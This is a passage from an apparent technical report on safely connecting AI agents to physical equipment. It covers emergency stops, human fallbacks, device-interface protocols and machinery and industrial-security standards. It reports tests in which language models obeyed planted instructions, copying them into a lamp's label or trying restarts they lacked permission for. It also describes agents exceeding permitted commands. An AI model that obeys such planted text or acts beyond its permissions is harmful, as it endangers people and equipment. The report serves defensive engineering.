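| 0 | The actuators lose power immediately | A spring closes a burner's gas valve |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then the actuators lose power | A motor brakes a centrifuge that would otherwise spin for minutes |
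| 2 | The machine stops under control and keeps its power | A robot arm holds a heavy part in the air |

An emergency stop is usually a red button that a person presses when something goes wrong. Under ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, it must use stop category 0 or 1, both of which remove power, because a machine that keeps its power might move again. Pressing the button normally breaks a circuit, so a cut cable also stops the machine. The stop overrides every other command. After the button is released, the machine must stay stopped until a separate, deliberate action restarts it.

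The emergency stop must work without the agent or its network because people will need it when either has failed. A typed instruction to stop has to pass through a network and a language model, which may misinterpret the message or take a minute to respond. An agent still working toward its target could also restart the machine. An on-screen stop button is convenient for ordinary use, but it can't replace a wired one.

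The designer still has to decide which parts lose power. The reactor's button should stop the feed and leave the cooling on. A ventilator shouldn't have a button that simply cuts its power, since a frightened visitor might press it.

### A fallback that depends on people

Waiting for a person would have been much safer for Cruise's taxi, but it can cause problems when many machines need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights. The robotaxi company Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car occasionally requests confirmation from remote staff before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion.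 Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights on.

Waymo doesn't say how many requests there were or how long the cars waited, but an invented example shows how quickly a queue can grow. Suppose ten people each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal day they receive five a minute. If a power cut raises this to 30, the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request will take 15 minutes to reach a person.

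Stopping can be safe for one car but harmful when hundreds do it. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stalled cars blocked others. Staff may then have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. Waymo eventually paused the service and told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves.

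Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they worked in smaller outages. It is now giving the cars information about power cuts so that they can proceed without confirmation more often. Koopman called for a tougher response in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), arguing that after a failure in a blackout, regulators should demand proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could cut power and phone service and block roads at the same time, so neither remote help nor pulling over would be dependable.

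The same problem could affect agents in buildings. If 500 buildings rely on one cloud model and one support desk, an outage at the model's provider will switch all 500 to their fallbacks in the same minute. Each fallback should therefore work without help from the support desk, and the owner should test what happens when every site switches to its fallback at once.

### Running the plant by hand

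The last fallback is often manual control by people. SANS, a cyber security training organisation, asked 696 people who work with industrial control systems how long their critical processes could keep producing safely under manual control, without the central control system. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that only 15% said they could do so for more than 48 hours, another 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% didn't know.

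These are self-assessments, and the question was about losing the whole central control system. A plant that loses only a setpoint-changing agent still has its conventional controllers, so far more than 15% of plants could probably manage without one. But other results from the same survey cast doubt on plans that rely on manual control. In a smaller sample of security chiefs, everyone expected their plants to keep running if the business network were completely compromised, and 62% counted on temporary manual control. Yet plant managers and frontline staff, who would have to do the work, had to take part in only 58% of the organisations' practice exercises. Of all respondents, 68% said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay the response or create severe operational risk.

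An agent may make this worse if staff lose their manual skills, a risk CISA also points out. The veterans who remember how to run the plant will eventually retire. CISA recommends training staff to check the AI's output in other ways, such as with separate sensors or their own senses.

Governments now want critical infrastructure to be able to run cut off from outside networks for far longer than 48 hours. The Australian Signals Directorate's *New guidance to help fortify Australia’s critical infrastructure* encourages operators to be able to run in isolation for three months, and CISA advises planning for "weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive. Isolation would also disconnect any agent that runs in the cloud. A fallback that holds the last setpoint may be fine for an afternoon, but a setpoint from September will not suit conditions in December. The plant therefore needs conventional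 control programs that staff keep up to date, and people who can adjust them.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because testing one alone may not reveal what it depends on. Owners can test the loss of an agent more easily by switching it off on ordinary days and letting the staff run the plant. If the agent saves 10% of the energy bill, two days a month without it would cost the owner about 0.7% of the bill. The tests should cover nights, weekends and shifts without the most experienced operator.

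## What must the device's interface declare and check?

The interface between an agent and a device must declare what each command does, its units and limits, the device's current state, and which actions the agent can safely repeat or undo. It must also check who sent each command, whether the sender has permission, whether the values are acceptable, and whether anyone else is using the device. Declarations help the agent choose good commands, but it may still send a bad one, which only a check can stop. Existing standards differ mainly in how much they check, and none of them can establish that a declared limit is correct.

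### What the agent needs to know

Suppose an agent operates a pump that adds acid to a tank of water.

| Declaration | For the acid pump | Possible mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of each command | "Add" runs the pump until it has delivered the requested volume | The agent expects the pump to stop at the right acidity |
| Unit | Millilitres | The agent means 50 microlitres, and the pump adds 1,000 times as much |
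| Range | 0 to 100 ml per command | The agent plans a single dose of 500 ml |
| State and its age | The acidity, measured 40 seconds ago | The agent relies on a reading from before the last dose |
| Whether it can repeat the action | A second "add 50 ml" adds another 50 ml | A reply gets lost, the agent tries again and doubles the dose |
| Whether it can undo the action | The pump cannot remove acid | The agent tries a large dose to see what happens |

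An action is *idempotent* if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting the pump's flow to 5 ml a minute is idempotent, but adding 50 ml is not. The designer can make the command to add 50 ml safe to repeat by numbering each request and having the pump ignore any number it has already handled.

The interface must declare units as well as ranges, because a range check can miss a unit mix-up. *Device Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a temperature of 72 and a model that sends that number to a device that takes degrees Celsius. If the user meant Fahrenheit, the right value was about 22 °C, but a water heater with a range of 5 to 95 °C would accept 72.

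Old measurements can be just as misleading. At full power, the hot-water tank in the earlier example warms by 1.4 °C a minute, so a five-minute-old reading may be 7 °C too low. Every measurement should therefore include the time the sensor took it. Zhu and Cai also want interfaces to give each measurement's uncertainty and the sensor's calibration data.

### Declared limits and enforced limits

Even if the pump's description gives a maximum of 100 ml, an agent that overlooks it or follows a planted instruction can still request 500 ml. The limit is enforced only if something outside the agent refuses the request. If a limit is enforced but not declared, agents have to discover it by running into it, as they did in Joo and Kim's air-handling plant. Ideally, the description and the check take the limit from the same file, so that nobody can update one and forget the other.

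For a request to add 50 ml, the interface should check:

- **Identity:** which agent sent the request, and for whom it is working.
- **Permission:** whether that agent may currently add acid, or only read the acidity.
- **Type:** whether the request contains a volume in the expected unit and nothing unexpected.
- **Range:** whether the volume is between 0 and 100 ml.
- **Exclusive access:** whether a technician or another program is already operating the pump.

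A hundred requests for 50 ml could each pass all five checks but together ruin the contents of the tank, so the safe operating envelope needs its own monitor.

The location of a check determines which commands it can stop. A check in the agent's own software can't stop commands from a second agent that runs different software. A check in a gateway covers every command that passes through it, but not those sent from a laptop plugged directly into the pump. A check in the pump's *firmware*, the program built into the device, covers every electronic command regardless of its source.

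The interface must also check permission at each action, because an owner may withdraw it in the middle of a task. Nexilume Research (2026), in *Nexus*, tested a system that does this. In six trials, the testers withdrew an agent's permission after it had read some data, and each time the system blocked its next attempt to write. The trials involved computers and phones, but a plant needs the same check. If the interface checks permission only at login, an agent whose permission an operator has just withdrawn could keep adding acid until its session ends.

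### Web of Things, MCP and the Device Context Protocol

The *Web of Things* is a set of standards from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). Its Thing Description lists a device's properties, actions and events, along with data types, security information and the protocols for reaching the device. *ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 1.1 can also mark an action as idempotent or "safe". Here "safe" means that the action doesn't change the device's internal state, so an action with this label could still hurt someone. A Thing Description is only a declaration, so the device or a gateway has to enforce it.

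The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets AI applications find and use tools. A server describes each tool and the inputs it accepts, and can add annotations about how the tool behaves. Li and colleagues note that the specification requires applications to treat annotations from untrusted servers as untrusted. This is sensible because a careless or malicious operator could label a dangerous command as harmless, but a trusted server's annotations can also be wrong about its equipment.

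Yang published the *Device Context Protocol* (DCP) in May 2026 for devices with very small chips. One version of MCP for such devices needs up to 74 KB of memory, while the DCP software on the device needs 0.6 KB of memory and 27.6 KB of storage. A *manifest* file declares the device's commands. A lamp's manifest might state that "set brightness" takes a percentage from 0 to 100, requires the permission "lamp.write", is idempotent and supports a *dry run*, in which the device predicts what a command would do without carrying it out.

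A program called the *bridge*, which runs on a separate computer, enforces the manifest. It passes a command to the device only after checking that the agent has a valid, unexpired permission token, that the command exists, and that every value has the right type and range. Yang recommends a dry run before irreversible actions such as unlocking a door. But a dry run relies on the device's prediction, which may be wrong, and conditions may change before the real command arrives.

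### Testing the Device Context Protocol with 675 commands

Yang tested these checks with a simple lamp that had three commands: set the brightness, set a text label and restart. Yang ran 60 adversarial prompts three times on each of five language models from four Chinese companies (DeepSeek V3, two versions of Qwen, GLM-4 and MiniMax M2.5). The prompts were designed to make the models send out-of-range values, confuse units, use wrong data types, issue unknown commands, issue commands beyond the agent's permissions or obey planted instructions. For the planted instructions, Yang adapted seven attack templates from AgentDojo, a security test for agents.

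The models produced 675 usable commands. Yang ran each through the checks of DCP, plain MCP, a version of MCP for small devices, and a carefully written description in OpenAPI, a common format for web services. A command counted as rejected if the checks refused it before anything reached the lamp.

| Type of command | DCP | OpenAPI | Both versions of MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart without permission (138 commands) | 100% rejected | 100% | 0% |
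| Planted instruction (160 commands) | 78% rejected | 78% | 1% |

The perfect score for restarts follows almost directly from the design, because the agents didn't have permission to restart the lamp and the bridge checked each command against a list of permissions. The more informative result is that the models tried to restart the lamp 138 times, and that the MCP tool descriptions had no place to record that the models lacked this permission.

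In 153 of the 160 cases, the model copied the attacker's planted instructions into the lamp's label, and in the other seven it obeyed them and tried to restart the lamp. DCP stopped all seven restarts. It also blocked 118 of the labels because they were too long or contained forbidden characters, but the other 35 got through. This hardly matters on a lamp, but another agent might later read such a label and follow the instruction in it.

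DCP rejected only 11% of the commands in the excessive-values category and 6% in the confused-units category, but the rest weren't necessarily dangerous. When a prompt asked for a brightness of 200, the models usually sent 100, so there was nothing to reject.

Yang also changed the protocol in response to the experiment. In a first run with 295 commands, DCP stopped 30% of the planted instructions and OpenAPI stopped 50%, because DCP had no way to limit the length or content of text. Yang added both limits and reran the same commands, and DCP then stopped 50%. The repair was useful, but it means the developer had already adjusted the protocol to this kind of attack. A figure caption in the paper still gives 50% for DCP and 5% for MCP, apparently left over from an earlier version of the experiment.

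The comparison with MCP partly measures how carefully someone wrote the descriptions, because MCP's input format can also express ranges and text patterns, and an MCP server can check permissions separately. OpenAPI's equal score suggests that complete limits and mandatory permissions matter more than the choice of protocol. Yang argues that DCP's advantage is its small size, since OpenAPI software wouldn't fit on the lamp's chip. But DCP's checks run in the bridge, on an ordinary computer that could also enforce OpenAPI rules and send the lamp a compact message.

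The bridge is also DCP's biggest weakness for dangerous equipment. The device treats every command it receives as already approved by the bridge. It can verify an optional signature on each message, but without that signature, anyone who can reach the device directly can bypass all the checks. Permissions are also coarse, because a token can allow "lamp.write" but can't limit how often the agent uses it. That is acceptable for a lamp, but it would let an agent burn out a motor by restarting it every ten seconds, as in the earlier example. One developer designed both the protocol and the experiment, and none of the models tested came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

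### The Model Hardware Standard

Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard* (MHS) is aimed at laboratory and factory equipment. Anthropic began it with the Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre, and opened a preview to selected laboratories and manufacturers on 27 August 2026. It works with any model and any device that has a programming interface.

Its central part is a *driver*, software that translates between a computer and a device. Connecting a device involves four steps:

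1. The driver offers a few simple commands, mainly "read" (such as "get temperature") and "write" (such as "set temperature").
2. The user adds facts that the code doesn't contain, such as the weight of a robot arm, as *tags* in ordinary language. The user can write them or let an agent ask questions and fill them in.
3. The driver turns this information into a reference file, which lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce.
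4. The agent reads the file and operates the device through MCP, typed commands or code. For fast or long tasks, it can write a script that runs without a decision from the model at every step.

The file is thus both a declaration for the agent and, supposedly, a list of enforced limits. *Holding the Light* (2026), by QuEra, the quantum computing company that took part in the preview, states that MHS enforces the device's declared limits, interlocks and emergency stops at the hardware interface, independently of the model. In its announcement, QuEra (2026) describes agents as working within these limits "by default", which leaves open who could change that default.

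Outsiders could not check the enforcement when the preview began. On 29 August, *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary of the partners' reports by the IT consultancy noze, found that there was no public specification, no compliance tests and no written security model. An interlock that exists only in the driver would also fail the independence tests described earlier if the driver ran on the agent's computer.

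| Standard | What it declares | What enforces the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Web of Things | Properties, actions, data types, whether an action is idempotent | The device or a gateway, if someone programs it to |
| MCP | Tools, their inputs and their outputs | The server, if its developer adds the checks |
| DCP | Units, ranges, permissions, idempotence, support for dry runs | The bridge |
| MHS | Measurements, adjustable values, physical characteristics, safety limits | The hardware interface, according to a partner |

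### What happened in the pilots

QuEra's quantum computers need lasers that stay at an exact frequency, and after a large disturbance an expert used to spend 5 to 10 minutes restoring one. The company let Claude, Anthropic's model, experiment on a test rig worth about $0.7 million and write a program that restores the laser automatically. QuEra reported that the program succeeded in 695 of 700 trials (99.3%) across seven kinds of disturbance. Most recoveries took less than six seconds, and the hardest took 10 to 14. The five failures had a common cause in the test rig, and the program correctly reported them as failures.

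These figures measure a conventional program, because no agent took part in the 700 trials. Engineers can inspect such a program before it controls anything important, but the trials provide no evidence about how often an agent makes mistakes while in control.

Claude did control the laser directly when it tuned the settings that keep the frequency stable. It tried about 12,500 combinations. When some of them made the laser lose its frequency lock, the system restored the previous settings. None made the laser jump to a different stable frequency. According to noze, the agent could not diagnose hardware faults, and it often stopped to wait for a person's approval, so some experiments sat idle all night.

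In the pilot at Genentech, a biotechnology company, Claude coordinated a pipetting robot, a robot arm and an optical reader to measure the protein in samples. It found reasonable pipetting speeds of about 140 microlitres a second for water and 10 for a thicker protein solution. But protein solutions foam, and the bubbles distort both the volume and the measurement. Claude mistook the resulting errors for software bugs and retried in the same well with different settings, which created more bubbles. The researchers had to explain that the problem was physical and that Claude should move to a clean well and mix less. Claude did so for the rest of the run.

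A range limit would not have prevented this, because each new attempt was an ordinary pipetting command. The agent needed to know not to repeat the action in the same well after a bubble error. Someone could add that rule to the device's description, but only after learning of the problem.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested the protection by creating six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before anything moved. This is the right kind of test, but six cases are very few. Even if they were a random sample of possible faults, a system that misses more than a third of faults could plausibly block all six.

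### Who checks that the limits are right?

A driver can reliably enforce a limit that is wrong. Zhu and Cai point out that a common driver cannot infer accurate limits or guarantee that a device's tags are complete. They also note that the MHS preview's results came from Anthropic and its partners rather than an independent testing programme.

Manufacturers can supply the limits for their devices, but the owner has to lower any that are unsafe for the rest of the installation. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic is working with many manufacturers to sell devices with MHS already installed. A manufacturer knows its own product but not what the owner will connect it to. If a pump rated for 10 bar is connected to a glass vessel that bursts at 3 bar, the owner has to set the pump's limit below 3 bar.

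Other entries in the file can matter as much as the limits. Software from Tetsuwan Scientific, another MHS partner, lets a user write "spin at 15,000 rpm" without naming a centrifuge, then finds a suitable machine and converts the value into that machine's settings. The force on a sample depends on its distance from the rotor's centre as well as the rotor's speed, so at 15,000 rpm a sample 12 cm from the centre experiences 50% more force than one at 8 cm. If the file lists the wrong radius, the conversion may be wrong even though every value is within its range.

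Letting an agent interview the user about the equipment adds another risk, because the agent may help write the limits that later apply to it. Someone who knows the installation should compare every limit with the manual or the original safety calculation, and the agent should have no permission to edit the tags or the file afterwards. The owner should also disconnect the actuator and send commands slightly outside each limit to confirm that the interface refuses them. This test doesn't check whether the limits themselves are right. Whether a file of limits legally counts as a safety component depends on the rules for machinery.

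### Locks and logs at a scientific facility

Staff at the Advanced Photon Source, which produces intense X-rays for experiments at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, have used language-model agents on several instruments. In September 2026, they published advice for similar facilities in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026). The paper recommends treating the agent as a fallible operator and never relying on it to enforce physical safety. It recommends putting limits on movement, speed and exposure in the firmware or the control system where possible, and otherwise in fixed code that the agent can't change.

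They also recommend giving the agent high-level commands. An agent that needs an image should ask for one at a given position, and a tested program should then move the motors, open the shutter and read the detector in the right order. This leaves engineers far fewer combinations of commands to check.

For permissions, Du and colleagues suggest a separate gateway between the agent and the control system. It lets the agent read selected values and write only to the few its task requires. This restriction holds even if the agent's code changes or the agent writes a script that opens its own connection. The gateway can also limit how often the agent sends commands. These protections make it a stronger barrier than DCP's bridge, as long as the network offers no other route to the equipment.

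A *lock* gives one user at a time the right to operate an instrument. It should cover agents, control screens and scripts, record who holds it, expire if the holder crashes, and allow an operator to take over immediately. BAIT MCP, one of Argonne's tools, gets a simple lock from the existing control software, which allows only one operation at a time to change anything. During a scan, the software therefore rejects the agent's command to move a motor, but the agent can still read measurements.

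Du and colleagues acknowledge two gaps in this protection. BAIT MCP can't detect commands that bypass it, such as those from a technician who moves a motor by hand. It also has no approval step, because its designers left approval to the software that runs the agent. If that software has no approval step either, the agent moves the equipment without review. When an owner combines products from several suppliers, each supplier may assume that another one provides the check.

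Zhu and Cai recommend a log that records who sent each command, its values and result, who held the lock, and whether an operator intervened. They would also link each low-level command to the request behind it, in a record that nobody can alter later.

### Commands with an unknown outcome

If the agent tells the acid pump to add 50 ml and receives no reply, the pump may have done nothing, or it may have added the acid before the connection failed. Du and colleagues advise checking with the system that executes the commands before resending anything, since that system may have accepted the request even though no reply arrived.

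Li and colleagues at Huawei propose writing such rules into a *device capability contract*. For each command, the contract states when the agent may use it, what effect it should have, what evidence shows that the effect has occurred and what the agent may do after an interruption. For the acid pump, the evidence could be a flow meter reading, and the contract could forbid another dose until the agent has checked it. The agent uses the contract to plan, and separate software uses it to allow or refuse each command.

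Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that has to put an object into a cabinet. If the door was open and has since closed, the robot can safely open it again, because this restores a condition it needs. If the robot has tried to place the object but can't see whether it succeeded, it has to look before trying again, because repeating the placement may not be safe.

In simulations of industrial processes, households and robots, the system completed all 14 tasks it was supposed to complete and sent no forbidden commands. In another test, five kinds of agent software made 50 calls to unavailable devices when running without the system. With it, all 50 calls were blocked and all 50 permitted tasks were still completed. The guarantees hold only if every command passes through the system and the contracts are correct, so someone still has to check each contract against the real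 device.

*Nexus* includes a simpler protection against repeated actions. It gives each action a permanent number and records the result, so that a restarted agent can check what it has already done. When the testers made the agent's program crash, this reduced duplicate entries in a file from six per task to none, and it added about 0.9 seconds to a normal task. But if the crash came after the action and before the record, the agent couldn't determine whether the action had happened, so the resource had to detect the repeated number. The acid pump must therefore store each completed dose's number in its own memory, where it survives a crash of the agent, the gateway or the network.

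## What do the rules for industrial control and machinery require?

The rules for industrial control and machinery mostly cover the equipment and its protection rather than the agent. From 20 January 2027, new machines in the EU must stay safe when another device connects to them, when the network fails and when their control logic has an error. A learning system needs outside assessment if it performs a safety function. An agent that only sends setpoints through a fixed safety layer usually doesn't perform one, so it may go into service without anyone outside the project examining it.

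### Who assesses what

More specific standards build on IEC 61508, including IEC 61511 for the process industry and ISO 13849 for machinery, according to *AI at work* (2021), a review of technical standards for AI in the workplace.

| Standard | What it applies to | Who usually assesses it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | A component and its software | The manufacturer, often with an outside body | A flow meter for safety systems |
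| IEC 61511 | An installed safety function | The plant's owner and engineers | The flow meter, logic and gas valve of a fired heater |
| ISO 13849 | The safety-related controls of a machine | The machine's builder | The gate switch and motor cut-off of a robot cell |

According to Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), outside bodies such as Germany's TÜV inspection companies often assess components, which manufacturers can then reuse in different industries. But a component's certificate doesn't cover the installation. For example, a sensor, a logic unit and a valve that each fail on one demand in 200 are all good enough for SIL 2, but a safety function that needs all three fails on about three demands in 200, which is only good enough for SIL 1.

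Connecting an agent can invalidate the assessment of the installed function by causing more demands on it, as in the fired heater example. The components' certificates are unaffected, so an owner who only checks that every part has a certificate will miss this.

### Security zones

IEC 61508 leaves protection against attackers largely to other standards. According to the IEC, its draft third edition sets requirements on malicious action only for hazard and risk analysis, and refers designers to IEC 62443 for security.

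IEC 62443 divides a plant into *zones*, groups of equipment that need the same protection, and *conduits*, the controlled connections between them. Each zone has a target security level from 1 (protection against accidental misuse) to 4 (protection against well-funded, expert attackers). A plant could put its safety system in one zone, its ordinary controllers in another, and an agent that reads emails and manuals in a third. The conduit from the agent to the controllers might carry only new values for three setpoints, and the safety zone would accept no commands from the agent.

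Zones limit the damage a misled agent can do, but they can't prevent anyone from misleading it. If a planted instruction makes the agent request the highest permitted temperature, the request will pass through the conduit like any other, so the setpoint limits themselves must still be safe.

Certificates under IEC 62443 also differ in what they cover. In July 2026, Panasonic Industry obtained one under part 4-1, which concerns how a manufacturer develops secure products (Hackett, 2026, *Panasonic Industry obtains IEC 62443-4-1 certification for industrial automation & control systems*). A month later, the certification programme ISASecure introduced a scheme for components used in highly critical applications (Automation World, 2026, *ISASecure Launches HCSA Certification Scheme For High-Criticality Industrial Components*). Neither certificate shows that a particular plant has divided its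 systems into sensible zones.

### Which editions are current

| Document | Current version in late 2026 | Next version |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Edition 2, from 2010 | Edition 3, expected in early 2027 |
| IEC 61511 | The 2016 edition, with a 2017 amendment to part 1 | None announced |
| ISO 13849-1 | The 2023 edition | None announced |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, on AI and functional safety | The first edition, from January 2024 | TS 22440, still a draft |

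The forecast for IEC 61508 comes from The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. The IEC registered the final text of the new software part for formal approval on 1 June 2026. An owner planning a 2027 installation should therefore find out which edition the assessor will use.

The pack sold as "IEC 61511:2026", which the IEC (2026) released in February, contains only parts published between 2016 and 2020. Its name makes it easy to mistake for a new edition of the standard.

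### How the AI standards classify an agent

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) distinguishes three ways AI can relate to safety functions. AI can be part of a safety function, a conventional safety function can protect equipment that AI controls, or engineers can use AI to design a safety function. Most agents, in the sense used here, fall into the second category.

TR 5469 gives only guidance. Its successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements for the same three cases, according to the German standards body DIN. ISO/IEC closed comments on the draft of TS 22440's third part, which contains examples, in April 2026.

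The report also grades AI by how closely it is involved in safety. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes the six usage levels. At level A1, the AI is in the safety system and makes decisions automatically. At level D, it is outside the safety function and can't affect it, because the designers have separated the AI from the safety function and controlled the AI's behaviour.

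A separate scale classifies the technology by how far engineers can use existing safety standards to develop and review it: fully for class I, partly for class II, and not at all for class III. A large language model probably belongs in class III, since nobody can inspect it as those standards require. The class doesn't matter at level D, because existing risk-reduction methods apply to the conventional protection.

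Flehmig and colleagues apply the scheme to a system for refuelling ships with compressed hydrogen. Hydrogen can burn in air at concentrations as low as 4%, and gas leaking inside a ship can build up within seconds. Their AI estimates the size of a leak from early sensor readings, then forecasts how the gas will spread, so that operators can act before an emergency shutdown. A conventional logic unit triggers the shutdown when the gas reaches the flammable limit, whatever the AI predicts. Flehmig and colleagues classify the AI as level D.

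This is an easy case because the AI only advises. Level D would be harder to justify for an agent that controls the refuelling pump. The agent could cause the leak or the high pressure that the shutdown has to handle, and it could trigger the shutdown often enough to wear out the valves. Its designers would have to show that neither happens, or accept a stricter level.

In the example, the AI and the shutdown can also share sensors. An agent that controlled the pump would need sensors separate from the shutdown's, for the same reason that an interlock must not share a sensor with the agent.

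TR 5469 suggests three protective designs, which designers can combine:

- A conventional backup takes over when the AI's output is unsafe, as in the Simplex architecture.
- A supervisor restricts the AI to a safe set of actions, as a safety filter does.
- Several AI systems vote on the output.

Voting is the weakest of these for language models. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake, and even different models may all produce wrong outputs from the same false document.

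### What the Machinery Regulation demands of a machine

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. It covers assemblies that have a drive system and at least one moving part. A robot arm is therefore machinery, but a tank with an electric heater and no pump isn't. The regulation also excludes cars, seagoing ships, most household appliances and machines built specially for temporary use in laboratory research.

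Suppose a robot arm stacks boxes inside a fence, and an agent tells it where and how fast to move. The arm's manufacturer has to meet the requirements in Annex III, and these are the most relevant.

| Section | Requirement | What it means for the arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1.9 | Connecting another device, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard | No message from the agent's server can make the arm dangerous |
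| 1.2.1 | Errors in the control logic must not create a hazard | The protection works even if the agent reasons badly |
| 1.2.1 | Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if this could create a hazard | The agent can't raise the safe speed limit |
| 1.2.1 | An autonomous machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space | The arm can't reach over the fence, even if that would save time |
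| 1.2.6 | Losing or regaining power or the network must not create a hazard | The arm neither drops its box nor starts suddenly when the connection returns |

Section 1.1.9 is the closest the law comes to a criterion for which machines an AI agent may control. The connected machine itself must meet the requirement, so the manufacturer can't comply by trusting whatever connects to it. The section also requires safety-critical software and data to be protected against accidental or deliberate corruption. The machine must collect evidence of changes to its software and configuration, including authorised changes.

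The requirement on errors in control logic may matter even more. If the agent is part of the control system, its mistakes are errors in control logic. No manufacturer can rule out such mistakes in a language model, so the rest of the machine has to keep them from causing harm.

Most of these duties apply only to hazards that arise under conditions the manufacturer foresaw or in foreseeable abnormal situations. A manufacturer that sells an arm with a programming interface in 2027 would find it hard to argue convincingly that nobody could expect an agent to operate it. If the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet an objective in full, the regulation requires only that the design come as close as possible.

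In machines with self-evolving behaviour, software that performs a safety function must record data about its safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. A log of safety software versions and interventions must stay available for five years. Neither rule covers ordinary commands from an agent, such as "move to position 12", so an owner who wants to be able to reconstruct an accident needs a fuller log than the law requires.

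Some requirements written for human operators also affect agents. Before a machine starts, the operator must be able to check from the control position that nobody is in danger. Otherwise the machine must prevent the start while someone is in the danger zone, or at least give a warning and leave time to escape. An agent in a distant data centre can't look behind a robot arm, so automatic detection is the best choice. The ergonomic rules also require manufacturers to avoid monitoring that demands long concentration. A design that relies on someone watching the agent for eight hours conflicts with this principle, and the evidence on complacency suggests that it wouldn't work.

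### When a learning system needs outside assessment

Every manufacturer has to carry out a conformity assessment, but not always with an outside body. The regulation sorts products into three groups:

- For products in part A of Annex I, an officially approved outside body, called a *notified body*, must take part.
- For products in part B, the manufacturer can do the assessment alone if it follows harmonised standards, or official EU specifications, that cover all the relevant requirements. A *harmonised* standard is one that the EU recognises as a way of meeting its law.
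- For everything else, the manufacturer does the assessment alone.

Part A has only six entries. Two cover systems "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions", either sold separately or built into a machine. When such a system is built in, the outside assessment covers only that system.

| System in the robot cell | Group | Outside body |
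|---|---|---|
| Agent that sends positions and speeds through a fixed safety controller | Not listed | No |
| The fixed safety controller, if sold separately | Part B | Only if harmonised standards or EU specifications don't cover it or its maker doesn't follow them |
| Learning camera system that stops the arm when it detects a person | Part A | Yes |
| Built-in learning agent that the manufacturer relies on to slow the arm near people | Part A | Yes |

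The agents in the first and last rows could run on the same model. They differ in whether the safety of the people around the arm depends on them. A manufacturer can therefore avoid outside assessment of the agent by having a conventional controller protect those people, which is also the safer design. But the manufacturer can't then claim in its risk assessment that the agent reduces the risk.

The safety controller's maker should not rely on IEC 61508 alone. Gofore points out that this standard is not harmonised under EU law, so following it doesn't let the maker skip assessment by an outside body.

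The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is less clear which agents count. A language model whose weights stay fixed doesn't learn in the usual sense, but an agent built on it may save notes and act differently the next day. A manufacturer could argue that a fixed model falls outside part A even when people's safety depends on it. Accepting that argument would exempt a system at least as unpredictable as the ones the rule covers, so a cautious manufacturer would involve an outside body anyway.

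### Adding an agent to a machine already in use

Many agents will be added to a machine after the manufacturer has sold it. If adding the agent is a *substantial modification*, the owner takes on the manufacturer's duties. A substantial modification can be purely digital. The manufacturer must not have foreseen it, and it must create a hazard or increase a risk. It must also call for either new guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

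If the agent only changes the order in which the arm stacks boxes, the existing fence and limits should be enough. If the owner removes the fence so that people can work beside the arm, a scanner has to stop the arm when someone comes close. Connecting the scanner changes the safety control system, so the owner, if a business, has to assess the modified machine and declare that it conforms to the regulation.

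This definition leaves a gap. Suppose the agent makes the arm run into its protective stop twice a week instead of twice a year. The risk has increased, but the remedy may be to test the stop more often or replace it with a more reliable one. Neither remedy adds a protective device that changes the control system, so the modification may not count as substantial. The owner then has to catch the problem in the safety calculation.

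### Could a Model Hardware Standard file be a safety component?

TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* suggests that a Model Hardware Standard file for a robot arm may be a regulated safety component. It argues that a file performs a safety function when it limits the arm's speed and angles.

This is possible under the regulation's definition. A safety component can be digital, and the regulation's list of examples includes "software ensuring safety functions". But the component must be designed or intended for a safety function and placed on the market independently, and its failure must endanger people. The machine must also be able to work without it or with an ordinary part in its place.

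Most files would fail at least one condition. A limit that only protects the gearbox has no safety function in this sense. A file isn't independently on the market if an owner writes it for one arm or a manufacturer delivers it as part of the arm. If a separate safety controller keeps the speed at a safe level, a mistake in the file doesn't by itself endanger anyone.

A stronger candidate would be a package of limits, and software that enforces them, that a company supplies for other manufacturers' robot arms, if people's safety depends on it. Supplying it for free wouldn't exempt the company if it did so as part of its business. The package still wouldn't fall under the part A entries for machine learning, because fixed limits don't learn. TNW's subheading, that machinery safety functions "are about to need a notified body", is therefore too broad, though the article itself limits the claim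 to high-risk categories.

The regulation bans hazardous changes to settings, so if a file protects people, preventing the agent from loosening the file's limits after setup is a legal matter as well as good practice.

### How machinery left the direct scope of the AI Act

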